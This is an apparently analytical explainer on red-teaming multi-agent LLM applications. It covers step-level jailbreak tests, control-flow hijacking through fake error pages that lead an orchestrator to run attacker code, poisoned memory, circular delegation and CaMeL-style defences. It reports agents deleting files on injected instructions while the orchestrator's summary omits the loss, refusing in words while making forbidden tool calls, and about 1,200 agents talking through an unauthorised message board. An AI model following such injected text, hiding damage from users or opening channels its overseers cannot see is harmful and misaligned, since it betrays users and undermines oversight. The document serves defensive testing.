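The researchers used LangGraph to build a sales assistant for shops on Shopify, an e-commerce platform. The main agent talks to the shop's owner and sends work to a manager agent that writes reports. The manager sends work to four analyst agents, which cover revenue, product performance, strategy and orders. Between them, the agents can run Python code and search the web and stored documents. All six use GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download.

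This assistant has two levels of delegation, while the coffee-grinder shop has one. An analyst's findings pass through the manager and then the main agent, and either can shorten them before they reach the owner.

The team gave the assistant four inputs in a row, chosen so that the run would use every agent, tool and memory. The run contained 29 model calls, and the team treated each one as a point to test.

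### From spans to two graphs

AgentSeer is the team's program for dividing a run into steps. It gets spans from MLflow, an open-source tool for logging machine-learning work, and sorts them by matching patterns in their metadata. Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *AgentSeer*, a short demonstration paper, that this parser follows fixed rules. The same trace therefore always produces the same graph, which wouldn't be guaranteed if a language model sorted the spans.

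The program draws two graphs. The action graph has a node for each model call, in chronological order, and lines that show how information passed from one call to later ones. The component graph has nodes for agents, tools and memories, and separates each agent's short-term memory from the long-term memory in the document store. Each action lists the components in its input and output, so a tester who finds a weak step can see which agent, tools and memories were involved.

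AgentSeer works only with LangGraph, MLflow and one particular database for long-term memory. A tester with a different setup can build similar graphs from traces in the common format defined by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* use the operation name `invoke_agent` for running an agent. A model call is usually named `chat`, and the *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* use `execute_tool` for running a tool. The fields `gen_ai.agent.name` and `gen_ai.tool.name` identify the agent and the tool.

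The table below shows Research's part of the grinder request in this format. To keep it short, it leaves out the other two sub-agents and the maker's warranty page.

| Span | Inside span | Operation | Agent | Tool | Content, if recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | `invoke_agent` | Desk | – | The customer's message and the final answer |
| 2 | 1 | `chat` | Desk | – | Desk asks for Research |
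| 3 | 1 | `invoke_agent` | Research | – | The task: find the warranty terms |
| 4 | 3 | `chat` | Research | – | Research asks for `fetch_page` |
| 5 | 3 | `execute_tool` | Research | `fetch_page` | The forum thread with the stranger's comment |
| 6 | 3 | `chat` | Research | – | Research asks for `email_supplier` |
| 7 | 3 | `execute_tool` | Research | `email_supplier` | The stranger's address and the customer's details |
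| 8 | 3 | `chat` | Research | – | One sentence about the warranty |
| 9 | 1 | `chat` | Desk | – | The answer to the customer |

Four rules turn the table into graphs.

1. Make a node for each agent name and each tool name.
2. Where one agent's `invoke_agent` span is inside another's, draw a line from the outer agent to the inner one.
3. Where an `execute_tool` span is inside an agent's span, draw a line from the agent to the tool.
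4. For the action graph, keep only the `chat` spans and connect them in the order in which text passed between them.

```
Action graph:     2 Desk → 4 Research → 6 Research → 8 Research → 9 Desk

Component graph:  Desk → Research → fetch_page
                         Research → email_supplier
```

An AgentSeer-style test could insert a message at five places here, one for each `chat` span. The stranger's comment first appeared in Research's context at span 6, and Research followed it in that same step.

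The rules depend on good labels. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, tells developers to give each sub-agent its own name and to have the calling agent record the `invoke_agent` span. Its product shows unnamed spans as "Unknown". If Orders, Refunds and Research all lacked names, the first rule would merge them into a single node with all five tools. The second rule also misses handoffs because their spans appear side by side. As of spring 2026, the conventions' list of operations doesn't include handoffs, so the tester must look for the framework's own record of them.

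The last column of the table is often empty. By default, OpenTelemetry advises against recording instructions, inputs or outputs, because they are large and may be private. The arguments and results of tool calls are also optional. A default trace of the grinder request would show that Research called `email_supplier`, but not that the address belonged to a stranger. It also couldn't be used for AgentSeer's kind of test, because rerunning a step requires the text the model received there. OpenTelemetry suggests recording this content on the spans before an application goes live, and in a separate store with its own access controls afterwards.

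The format is still changing. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a split of `invoke_agent` in 1.41 into one kind of span for remote agents and another for agents in the same program. OpenTelemetry moved these conventions into a separate repository in June 2026. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from the vendor TrueFoundry, that repository had no official release as of August 21. A parser written for one version may silently miss spans from another, so a tester should record the version along with the trace.

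### Attacking the model on its own

As a baseline, Wicaksono and colleagues first tested GPT-OSS-20B outside the application. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests for testing models, and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked directly.

A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then generated a prompt to get round each refusal and revised it based on the target's reply, for up to four rounds. GPT-4o-mini also graded the replies from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and only a 10 counted as a success. The attack succeeded on 15 of the 38 objectives (39.47%). Nine of the successful prompts relied on role-play, six on a claim of authority and none on logical argument.

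The grades measure what the model wrote, not what it did with its tools.

### The same prompts at 29 steps

The researchers then tested the 15 successful prompts in the application. At each of the 29 steps, they appended a prompt to the context the model had received and ran the model again. They tried each prompt as a message from a human and as a message from an AI. Where the context ended with a tool call, they also tried the prompt as a tool result.

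Success rates ranged from 13% (2 of 15 prompts) at the most resistant step to 87% (13 of 15) at the weakest. Some of that spread is due to chance, because even if all 29 steps had a true success rate of 50%, their measured rates would still range from roughly 25% to 75%. The actual range is wider, so the context probably does make a difference, but the exact ranking of the steps is not very reliable.

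Prompts disguised as human messages succeeded 57% of the time on average, compared with 42% for AI messages and 40% for tool results. Adding a passage to link the existing context to the attack lowered the rate for human messages to 40% but raised the other two. The rate for tool results matters most to a defender, because anyone who can edit a web page may be able to influence a tool result. An outsider would have trouble inserting a human message in the middle of a run, since no human normally speaks to an analyst at that point.

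The paper describes these averages as a drop in effectiveness because all 15 prompts had worked against the model alone. But the team chose the prompts because they had worked once, and a prompt that works once may fail on the next try, even against the model alone. The paper reports no second run of them against the model alone, so it is unknown how much of the drop comes from the application.

### Attacks refined in context

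The experiment behind the "agentic-only" claim used 15 objectives selected from the 23 that had failed against the model alone. This time the attacker model could read the whole context at each step, including the conversation, tool results and memory, and it had five rounds to refine its prompt.

The attacks succeeded 46% of the time at steps that ended in a tool call and 37% of the time at other steps. The paper reports this nine-point gap as 24% higher vulnerability, which is a relative increase. Contexts ranged from 2,000 to 5,500 tokens (pieces of words that models process), and longer contexts were not clearly more or less vulnerable.

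The results for individual tools were as follows.

| Tool at the step | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Transfer to the strategic analyst | 67% |
| Transfer to the product performance analyst | 60% |
| Run Python code | 51% |
| Transfer to the order analyst | 27% |

Wicaksono and colleagues conclude that transfers between agents carry the highest risk and that "knowledge retrieval" carries less, at 27%. But the tool they list for that 27% is itself a transfer, to the order analyst. Two transfers are therefore at the top of the table and a third is at the bottom, so the table is poor support for a general rule about transfers.

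The samples are also small. If each transfer appeared at one step, the rates of 67% and 27% mean 10 and 4 successes out of 15. Two equally weak steps would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in fifteen. The table gives developers a reason to test each transfer separately, since the results for one may not hold for another, but it is too little evidence to justify protecting only the transfers.

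The rates also don't show that an attacker could take over a delegation, because the judge graded only the model's reply at a frozen step. The team didn't check whether an analyst then received a harmful task and carried it out.

### Are the weaknesses really "agentic-only"?

An objective counted as resistant if one series of four rounds failed against the model alone. Inside the application, the same objective got a series of five rounds at each of 29 steps, or up to 145 rounds. More tries find more weaknesses, even if nothing else changes. If each round succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in *n* rounds is

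1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, an attack succeeds about 8% of the time over four rounds and about 95% of the time over 145 rounds. The model could therefore look safe against an objective when tested on its own and weak when tested in the application, even if it was equally likely to give way in each round of both tests.

This doesn't explain the averages of 46% and 37%, because each covers series of only five rounds, but a rough calculation shows that chance could account for much of those too. If all 38 objectives were equally hard, a success rate of 39.47% in four rounds would imply that *p* is about 12%. Five new rounds against the model alone, without the application, would then succeed on about 47% of the objectives that had failed before. That is as high as the 46% at tool-calling steps and higher than the 37% elsewhere.

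The objectives were surely not equally hard, and those that failed the first time were probably harder than average. Each round also builds on the one before, so the rounds aren't independent. The true figure for a second attempt is therefore likely to be below 47%, by an unknown amount. The paper doesn't report a simple control, which would be to attack the model alone again on the same 15 objectives, with five rounds each, repeating this as often as in the application.

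Unequal numbers of attempts can change conclusions in practice. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three open-weight models, and the ranking of two attacks reversed when they changed the number and arrangement of attempts. The choice of judge mattered even more. Attacks in less common languages had a success rate of 96.0% when a program looked for keywords and 2.7% when a model graded the replies. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving each side of a comparison the same number of responses and checking the judge's accuracy.

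Luck also seems to have played a part in the successful attacks. When Wicaksono and colleagues replayed prompts that had succeeded in the application, using identical contexts and no further refinement, effectiveness fell by 50–80% on average. At one step, the success rate fell from 67% to 20% on a single retry. At another, it stayed at 13.3% with one, three or five tries, so a few prompts seem to work reliably. An attacker who can try many times may not mind a prompt that usually fails, but a tester who records a single success as a fixed property of that step will have trouble reproducing it for the developer.

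The gap between tool-calling steps and other steps is more reliable, because both had five rounds. The evidence supports the claim that the same model resists attacks better at some steps of a run than at others, and that tests of the model alone don't show which steps those are. This is a narrower claim than "agentic-only".

### A weak step may be out of reach

The testers started each of these attacks by inserting a message in the middle of a run. The results show whether an input has an effect, but not whether it would reach that point in a real attack or whether the user would see any sign of it.

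In the shop, a tester could add a false instruction directly to Refunds' context and find that Refunds follows it. That would be a real weakness, but the tester would still have to find a delegation path that could carry a stranger's text to Refunds, which the graph helps with. The note in the customer's file is one such path, so the developer should treat the weakness as urgent. If no path existed, the developer could fix the weakness later, although a new tool or handoff might create a path at any time.

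To test the whole path, the tester has to plant the text where an outsider could. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) describes a test in which the tester seeds a poisoned document, lets the application retrieve it, and watches whether the agent picks the wrong tool or passes unsafe arguments. This kind of test is slower and fails more often, because the application may never open the document. Testing every step first shows which failures are worth testing this way.

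### Results from other models

No one outside the original team seems to have published a repeat of the six-agent experiment as of December 2026. The team also ran it on a second model, Google's Gemini-2.0-flash. In a companion paper with nearly the same title, Wicaksono and colleagues report that this model did the same work in 27 steps instead of 29.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemini-2.0-flash |
|---|---|---|
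| Success against the model alone | 15 of 38 (39.47%) | 22 of 44 (50.00%) |
| Replayed prompts, range across steps | 13–87% | 0–68% |
| Replayed as a human message, average | 57% | 28% |
| Replayed as a tool result, average | 40% | 0% |
| Refined in context, tool-calling steps | 46% | 24% |
| Refined in context, other steps | 37% | 15% |

The gap between tool-calling steps and other steps was again nine points, but the absolute rates were very different. Gemini was more vulnerable than GPT-OSS-20B when tested alone and less vulnerable inside the application, so a team choosing between them from the first row of the table would have picked the model that did worse inside the application. Gemini also resisted every attack disguised as a tool result, at least without the linking passage, so the 40% for GPT-OSS-20B isn't a general success rate for attacks through web pages and other outside material.

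In a 2026 version of the companion paper, Wicaksono and colleagues used the results for each step to rewrite the agents' prompts automatically. On GPT-OSS-20B, the average success rate of replayed attacks fell from 45.3% to 8.2%, and the average for attacks refined in context fell from 43.0% to 8.0%. On Gemini, the average for replayed attacks fell from 16.7% to 6.4%. This may be the project's most practical result for developers, because it required no change to the model.

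GPT-OSS-20B may have looked weaker than it is because the team ran it at low reasoning effort, which limits how much the model works through a request before answering. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) compared 34 models and found that stronger reasoning improved security but larger model size didn't. It tests frozen steps in a similar way, using "threat snapshots" that store the full context at the moment of attack, and draws on 194,331 different attacks written by volunteers and other contributors.

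Newer experiments have tested a simpler case, with one agent instead of six, to see whether a model that refuses a request in words also refuses to act on it. In *Mind the GAP* (a different project from AgentSeer, despite the title), Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six models tested sometimes refused in their text while making the forbidden tool call in the same reply. Promptfoo, which makes testing tools, lists GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the six. Even with system prompts that stressed safety, 219 such cases remained.

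Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, came closer to the matched comparison that AgentSeer's experiment lacks. They wrote each harmful request in three versions: one for plain chat, one with tools available, and one with tools and added pressure. Let *R* be the set of requests that a model refused in chat. Their main measure for the version with tools is

Δ = (number of requests in *R* that led to an unsafe tool call) / (number of requests in *R*)

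The measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat, so a model that refuses few requests doesn't automatically score worse. Fixed rules graded the tool calls by checking the tool's name and arguments for problems such as a missing approval number. These rules also flagged 1.4–3.4% of harmless runs.

Across five open-weight models, Δ ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, scored 23%. Command R's low score is weak evidence of safety, because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe. Safety reminders in the system prompt lowered Qwen's score from 63% to 39% and that of Gemma 3 27B from 25% to 3%. The requests with tools also named the tools to use, so some of the difference between requests with and without tools may come from the wording.

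*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found the same mismatch between text and tool calls in other open-weight models. The researchers tried to remove it by fine-tuning each model on 80 plain-text refusals. For some models, this also reduced harmful tool calls without affecting harmless ones. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests too, which made them safer but useless for tasks that need the tool.

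These studies support the advice in AgentSeer's papers to test agents' actions as well as their words. None of them included a sub-agent, so they don't test whether delegation adds a weakness of its own. The experiments on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, discussed later, are relevant to that question because they show that agents that each refuse a request can still produce an unsafe result together.

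### Branches that no run has taken

AgentSeer's four inputs reached every agent, tool and memory in the application. This is a sensible minimum, but a run can reach all of them and still miss many of the connections between them. For example, Microsoft's Python framework lets every agent hand off to every other by default, which gives the shop's four agents 12 possible handoffs. A run that goes from Desk to each sub-agent and back uses only six of these and misses the six between sub-agents.

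A graph built from traces can't show these lines. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (2026), which builds similar graphs to study flaws in open-source components, states that only events that actually occur appear in the graph. Graphs built from source code, such as AGENTFLOW's, can include lines that no run has used.

Repeating the same input helps a little, because agents don't always take the same route. If a branch appears in a fraction *q* of runs, the chance of missing it in *n* runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a branch that appears in one run out of 20, a tester who makes 20 runs will miss it 36% of the time, and needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Branches that need a special condition, such as a refund above $50, may never appear until the tester creates that condition. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* calls generating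 such test conditions automatically an open problem.

### Remote agents, shared stores and unlogged channels

A remote agent may leave only one span in the caller's trace. If the payment company ran Refunds on its own servers, the shop's trace would contain an `invoke_agent` span with the remote address, the time taken and perhaps the messages exchanged. Refunds' model and tool calls would be in the payment company's trace, if it kept one. The tester should mark such an agent as unexplored on the graph, because an agent with no visible tools otherwise looks harmless.

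Shared stores connect runs that look unrelated. If Refunds reads a poisoned note that Research saved weeks earlier, Research's trace shows a call to `save_note`, but Refunds' trace may show no call to fetch it, because the program loads the note automatically. Neither trace refers to the other. AgentSeer partly addresses this by listing the memories that appear in each step's input, but its published format represents the whole document store as one node, so it can show that two agents used the same store but not that one read what the other wrote.

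To make that connection, the developer has to give each note an identifier and record it when an agent writes the note and when an agent receives it. OpenTelemetry has an optional field that lists the documents an agent retrieved and their identifiers, but the developer would have to record the writes separately.

Agents may also communicate through unintended channels. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in supposedly isolated environments had communicated through an unauthorised message board (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A map of declared delegations would not have shown these connections.

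A tester can look for such channels by listing everything that two agents can both reach, such as a folder, a database or a public website, and drawing each on the map as a possible link between them. The tester can then check network and file logs to see whether any agent used these links. Those logs should be stored where the agents can't edit them, which is one reason *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* calls for tamper-resistant logs as well as complete traces.

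## AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT: unsafe results that no single agent explains

AgentSeer's tests look for steps where a model gives in to an attack. An application can also do harm without any such step. For example, a web agent accurately reports what it found on a page, the orchestrator reacts sensibly to the report, and a third agent runs the code the orchestrator requests. In March 2025, Triedman and colleagues showed that such attacks work in AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, an open-source framework whose agents play the roles in a software company.

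The attacks are a form of control-flow hijacking, a term from software security. A program's control flow is the order in which its instructions run, and an attacker who changes that order can cause harm with code that is harmless when run in its usual order. In a multi-agent application, the attacker changes which agent or tool runs next.

### How an accurate report can mislead

The attack exploits the difference between the data that agents produce and the metadata, such as error reports, that the orchestrator uses to choose the next agent. Both arrive as text, often in the same message, so only the model distinguishes them.

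AutoGen's usual team has a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder that writes programs and an executor that runs them. In one example, a user asks the team to summarize a web page that an attacker controls.

1. The orchestrator sends the web surfer to the page.
2. Where the article should be, the page has text that resembles an error report. It implies that the content will become available only after another step, which involves running code.
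3. The web surfer doesn't act on this text. It reports the error to the orchestrator, because that is what it found.
4. The orchestrator now has a status report from its own sub-agent about a failed task. Its job is to get past failures and it has an agent that runs code, so it picks that agent next.
5. The executor receives a task from the orchestrator, as it normally would, and runs the attacker's code.

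Unlike an ordinary injection, which needs the agent that reads it to misbehave, this one relies on the agent doing its job. A web surfer that relayed errors more faithfully would therefore make the attack more reliable.

### The 2025 trials

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen with three ways of choosing the next agent. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator writes a plan and revises it when progress stalls. In the selector design, a model picks the next speaker in a group chat. In the round-robin design, the agents take turns in a fixed order. The agents ran on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5. The hostile content came in local files, on web pages and in media other than text.

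Averaged across models, hostile web pages led to code execution in 45–64% of trials, depending on the framework and orchestrator. With GPT-4o alone, the range was 58–90%, and some combinations of model and orchestrator ran the code in every trial. Earlier kinds of indirect injection, which openly tell the model what to do, almost never worked.

The 45–64% range is probably too low. For AutoGen's three designs, the paper's summary table gives 58%, 64% and 58% for web pages. But its per-model results average 67%, 70% and 77%, and the lower numbers match the paper's results for local files. Two columns of the summary table seem to be swapped.

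In some runs, a sub-agent refused to help and the application completed the harmful action anyway. A refusal stops only the agent that makes it. The orchestrator treats the refusal like any other report of an unfinished task, and if it is good at recovering from failure, it may give the task to another agent. A tester who finds a refusal in a trace should therefore read to the end of the run.

Adding an agent to check the work doesn't necessarily help either. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked for programming advice from a page that also contained an instruction to delete a file. One sub-agent fetched the page and deleted the file. A second sub-agent, assigned to verify the first one's work, opened the same page and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator accepted both reports and summarised the page in its final answer without mentioning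 the missing file. Unlike the web surfer above, these sub-agents misbehaved, but the orchestrator's trust in their reports hid the damage in much the same way.

### What later tests have covered

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are now old models. Later work has tested newer ones, but with different attacks or frameworks, so it doesn't give a current success rate for the original attack.

The security company Trail of Bits came closest to repeating it in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), which rebuilds the web surfer and executor in Google's ADK. It presents demonstrations but no success rates. In one, a hostile page makes the web surfer transfer the work directly to the executor, so the attack doesn't require a bad decision by the orchestrator. In another, a page plants a false user preference in the application's memory, and the harm occurs only when the user later visits a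 different page.

The 2025 trials don't show whether splitting the work among agents causes the weakness, because their comparison with earlier injections changed the form of the attack as well as the number of agents. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) compared a single CrewAI agent with a team of seven, keeping the task, model, tools and browser the same. It ran this comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Two of the attacks were designed to steal passwords or login tokens. For each, the team was much more vulnerable than the single agent under at least one combination of model and settings, but resistance depended mostly on the model.

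Malla and Siby's third attack makes agents delegate in a circle. One hostile site asks the visiting agent for its role, and another tells a second agent to delegate a task back to the agent with that role. CrewAI treats each delegation as a tool call that stays open until an answer arrives, so circular delegation leaves a call unanswered and crashes the run. The attack worked in 80% of trials on average for three of the models, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected it 92% of the time. Warnings in the agents' prompts lowered one model's rate from 100% to 8% but helped the others only modestly. A single agent is immune because it has no other agent to delegate to. The researchers counted a success when CrewAI reported the unanswered call, so the framework is partly responsible and could reject circular delegation whatever the model does.

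The most encouraging results for new models are in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which introduces MultiAgentDojo, a multi-agent version of a standard injection benchmark. With no added defence, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, compared with 36.1% against the older GPT-4.1. But the injections printed in the paper openly address the AI and ask for an extra action. They don't imitate an error report, so GPT-5.5's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle a hijack.

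Teams that want ready-made test cases can start with *TAMAS*, a benchmark of 300 adversarial cases and 100 harmless tasks. *TAMAS* evaluates ten models in three configurations of AutoGen and CrewAI.

### Why the map needs return messages

Write *W*, *O* and *E* for what the web surfer, orchestrator and executor each produce from their input. A tester who checks them one at a time gives the web surfer a hostile page and gets an accurate report. The orchestrator makes sensible choices when it gets ordinary reports, and the executor correctly runs the code that the orchestrator sends. Every agent passes, but in the attack the application computes

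*E*(*O*(*W*(hostile page)))

and the tester has never tried that combination.

The same gap can appear in a map. Many diagrams of multi-agent applications show only who sends work to whom. In AutoGen's team with a central orchestrator, that gives four lines, one to each sub-agent, and a web page's text has nowhere to go after it reaches the web surfer. The route to the executor exists only once the tester adds the line that carries the web surfer's report back. For this layout, the tester should record:

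- four lines for tasks, from the orchestrator to each sub-agent;
- four lines for reports, from each sub-agent to the orchestrator, each with a note on whether the report can affect who goes next;
- lines to and from the orchestrator's written plan, if it keeps one, since a false report can stay there after the message itself is gone;
- the entry points, which are the user's request, web pages and files;
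- a line from the executor to the computer, and one from the computer's files back to the file surfer, because code can leave a file that an agent later reads.

The line from the computer back to the file surfer completes a loop. Trail of Bits demonstrates a similar loop, in which the executor creates a web page that the web surfer then visits. It advises developers to avoid such loops where they can.

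The round-robin layout has no orchestrator to mislead. The agents take turns in a fixed order, so a false report can't change who goes next, but it can change what the executor finds in the conversation when its turn comes. The tester should record:

- four lines for turns, which form a ring;
- the shared transcript as a memory, with a line into it from every agent and a line out of it to every agent;
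- the rule that ends the run, and any text that can trigger it;
- the same entry points, and the same lines between the agents and the computer.

The executor can read the web surfer's text directly from the transcript, even though the file surfer and the coder come between them in the ring. A filter on the coder's messages would therefore miss that text. If a framework with a central orchestrator also shows every agent the full conversation, as AutoGen's selector design does, the tester needs to add these transcript connections to the map of that system.

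A tester can safely check a report line by putting a false but harmless status on a page they control, then reading the trace to see which agent the orchestrator picks next. A control run with an ordinary version of the page shows what the orchestrator would have done without the false status.

### Limiting which agent may follow which

The most direct defence is to forbid the dangerous step. Trail of Bits recommends that the program, not a model, check the chain of commands before anything runs and block invalid transitions. With direct transfers this is simple because the developer can remove the transfer from the web surfer to the executor.

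Removing a line works less well with a central orchestrator, which legitimately needs to call both the web surfer and the executor. Each call looks normal when the program checks it separately, so the rule must cover the whole route. For example, once text from a web page has reached the orchestrator, the executor may run only with a person's approval. Enforcing this requires a record of where text came from, and Trail of Bits suggests attaching one to each input and extending it as the text moves between agents. But users often have good reasons to want such routes. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to read a library's documentation and try out the example needs the route from the web page to the executor.

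Per-agent permissions stop the web surfer from running code itself, but an attacker who hijacks the system can still run code through the executor, which has permission.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, warns that guarding one agent or message is not enough if an attacker can get the same effect by another route. In an example from Trail of Bits, a web surfer agent uses a model to screen text from the web for attacks. The attacker avoids this screening by putting the hostile text in the page's address, which the user pastes in.

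*Airlock* (2026) combines permissions with a live record of how information has moved between agents. After an alert, it isolates the affected part by cutting the necessary connections and lets the rest continue. In tests that included smart-home controls, it blocked every faulty action after the alert and preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than setups using A2A and LangGraph. It still depends on a timely alert.

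### Six agents and four defences

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured several of these defences separately. Their application analyses financial documents with an orchestrator and five sub-agents, for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 14 attack routes on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, with 50 hostile texts per route, and reported the highest rate among the three models for each route.

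The table gives the share of attacks that made an agent act outside its role.

| Defence | Through user input | Through tool results | Between agents | Through the orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in system prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters at every agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
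| Tool access limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four defences | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut overall success from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the bottom row by the number of routes, as in the baseline, gives 3.2% instead.

The row on tool access supports the concern about permissions. Limiting each agent to the tools for its role stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside that role, but attacks between agents succeeded as often as before.

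The 2.8% for signed messages is harder to interpret. A signature proves which agent sent a message, not that its contents are safe. In a hijack, the legitimate web surfer would put a valid signature on its report about the false error. The accompanying record of origin could help, but only if the receiving agent treats text from a web page differently from text that came from the user. Paul and Nandy say the improvement comes from the fact that injected instructions can't forge signatures, but that doesn't cover instructions that a legitimate agent relays and signs. Oddly, filters at every agent's boundary had no effect on attacks between agents, and the paper doesn't explain why.

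The defences added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow, and the filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. The paper doesn't report how many legitimate tasks the protected application could still finish. The tests used a fixed set of hostile texts, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the defences may do better.

### Protecting every agent is not enough

Peters-Gill and colleagues started from CaMeL, a 2025 defence for single agents that splits an agent's work between two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads web pages and other untrusted material, so an injected instruction can alter a summary but can't add a tool call to the program.

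The researchers gave this protection to all three agents in a small application running on GPT-5.2 and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator ran the same programs they would have run without the attack. But the orchestrator's program put the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into the task it sent to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole task as its user's request and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the outside address.

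Triedman and colleagues' attack reaches the orchestrator in a report, while this one also depends on the task the orchestrator sends next. In both attacks, untrusted text becomes trusted when one agent passes it to another.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the problem is general. Their proof assumes that an application has at least two agents in a hierarchy, that one of them has a tool whose results are untrusted, and that agents can put one tool's result into the next call. If the agent with the tool has a sub-agent, some user request will make the agent use the tool and put the result into the sub-agent's task. If the agent has only a parent, some user request will make the parent call the agent, take the result and include it in a second task for the same agent. Either way, untrusted text becomes an instruction, even though every agent is secure by itself. The proof doesn't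 show how often users make such requests.

In their extended version, multi-CaMeL, each delegation contains a written instruction, which the sub-agent's planning model can read, and a set of named values, which the model can't read but its program can use. The software that runs these programs blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's result.

On MultiAgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Protecting the agents individually therefore achieved nearly all of the reduction, but the remaining attacks all succeeded by crossing from one agent to another.

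The drawback was large for most models. "Tasks completed" in this table is the share of harmless tasks that the application finished when it was not under attack.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL on each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
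| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The average task completion rate fell from about 68% to 35%. Most failures happened because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data, so the agent couldn't add steps in response to results. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss modest for the strongest models, and Fable 5's results do look better when the tasks it refused are excluded (84.4% with multi-CaMeL, down from 91.1%). But GPT-5.5 lost about 21 percentage points on a benchmark where no attacks had succeeded against it. GPT-4.1 gained the most security but lost more than two-thirds of the tasks it had been able to finish. A developer could reasonably accept that tradeoff for an agent that moves money but not for one that drafts summaries.

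Multi-CaMeL doesn't remove the influence of status reports either. If the orchestrator's program has one branch for success and another for failure, a false error can still select the failure branch. It can't add a branch, so a tester can read the program and check where each branch leads. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee also covers only applications in which every sub-agent has a single parent and communicates only with that parent and its own sub-agents. This excludes AutoGen's round-robin team, where all agents read one transcript.

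## AgentFlow: recovering the agent graph from source code

A tester who has the source code can look for routes that no trace has recorded by using static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it. AgentFlow, which Wang and colleagues published in July 2026, reads a Python program, finds the agents, tools and memories it sets up, and maps the connections that the framework will create between them.

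### Why ordinary program analysis misses a handoff

A conventional static analyser builds a call graph, in which a line from one function to another means that the first calls the second. The analyser can draw that line because the call appears in the code.

The example in Wang and colleagues' paper is a small research assistant written with the OpenAI Agents SDK. ResearchAgent can search the web and hand off to OpsAgent, which can send email if a person approves. Shortened, the part that connects them looks like this:

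```python
ops = Agent(name="OpsAgent", tools=[send_email])
research = Agent(
    name="ResearchAgent",
    tools=[web_search],
    handoffs=[handoff(agent=ops)],
)
await Runner.run(research, request, session=memory)
```

This program creates an object, puts it in a list and gives the list to another object, but never calls `ops`. An ordinary analyser would record two calls to `Agent`, one to `handoff` and one to `Runner.run`, but no connection from ResearchAgent to OpsAgent. That connection exists only because the library turns the list into a tool, the model may call the tool, and the library's loop then switches agents. Analysing the library's code as well doesn't help much, because every application uses the same loop.

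Tools and memories have the same problem. No line of the program calls `send_email`, and the two agents can exchange information through the session even though neither passes a variable to the other.

A text search for `handoffs` would find this connection, but it would miss the same connection in CrewAI, where the developer may write only `allow_delegation=True`. It also wouldn't show what `ops` is if another file defines it. AgentFlow therefore has rules for each framework and translates what it finds into one common graph.

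### Six kinds of node and three graphs

Wang and colleagues call the result an Agent Dependency Graph. Its nodes are

*V* = *A* ∪ *I* ∪ *M* ∪ *C* ∪ *S* ∪ *G*

where no node belongs to two of the sets. Their *M* stands for models, not for memories as in the shop's graph.

| Set | Kind of node | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Agents | ResearchAgent, OpsAgent |
| *I* | Prompts | Each agent's instructions |
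| *M* | Models | GPT-4o |
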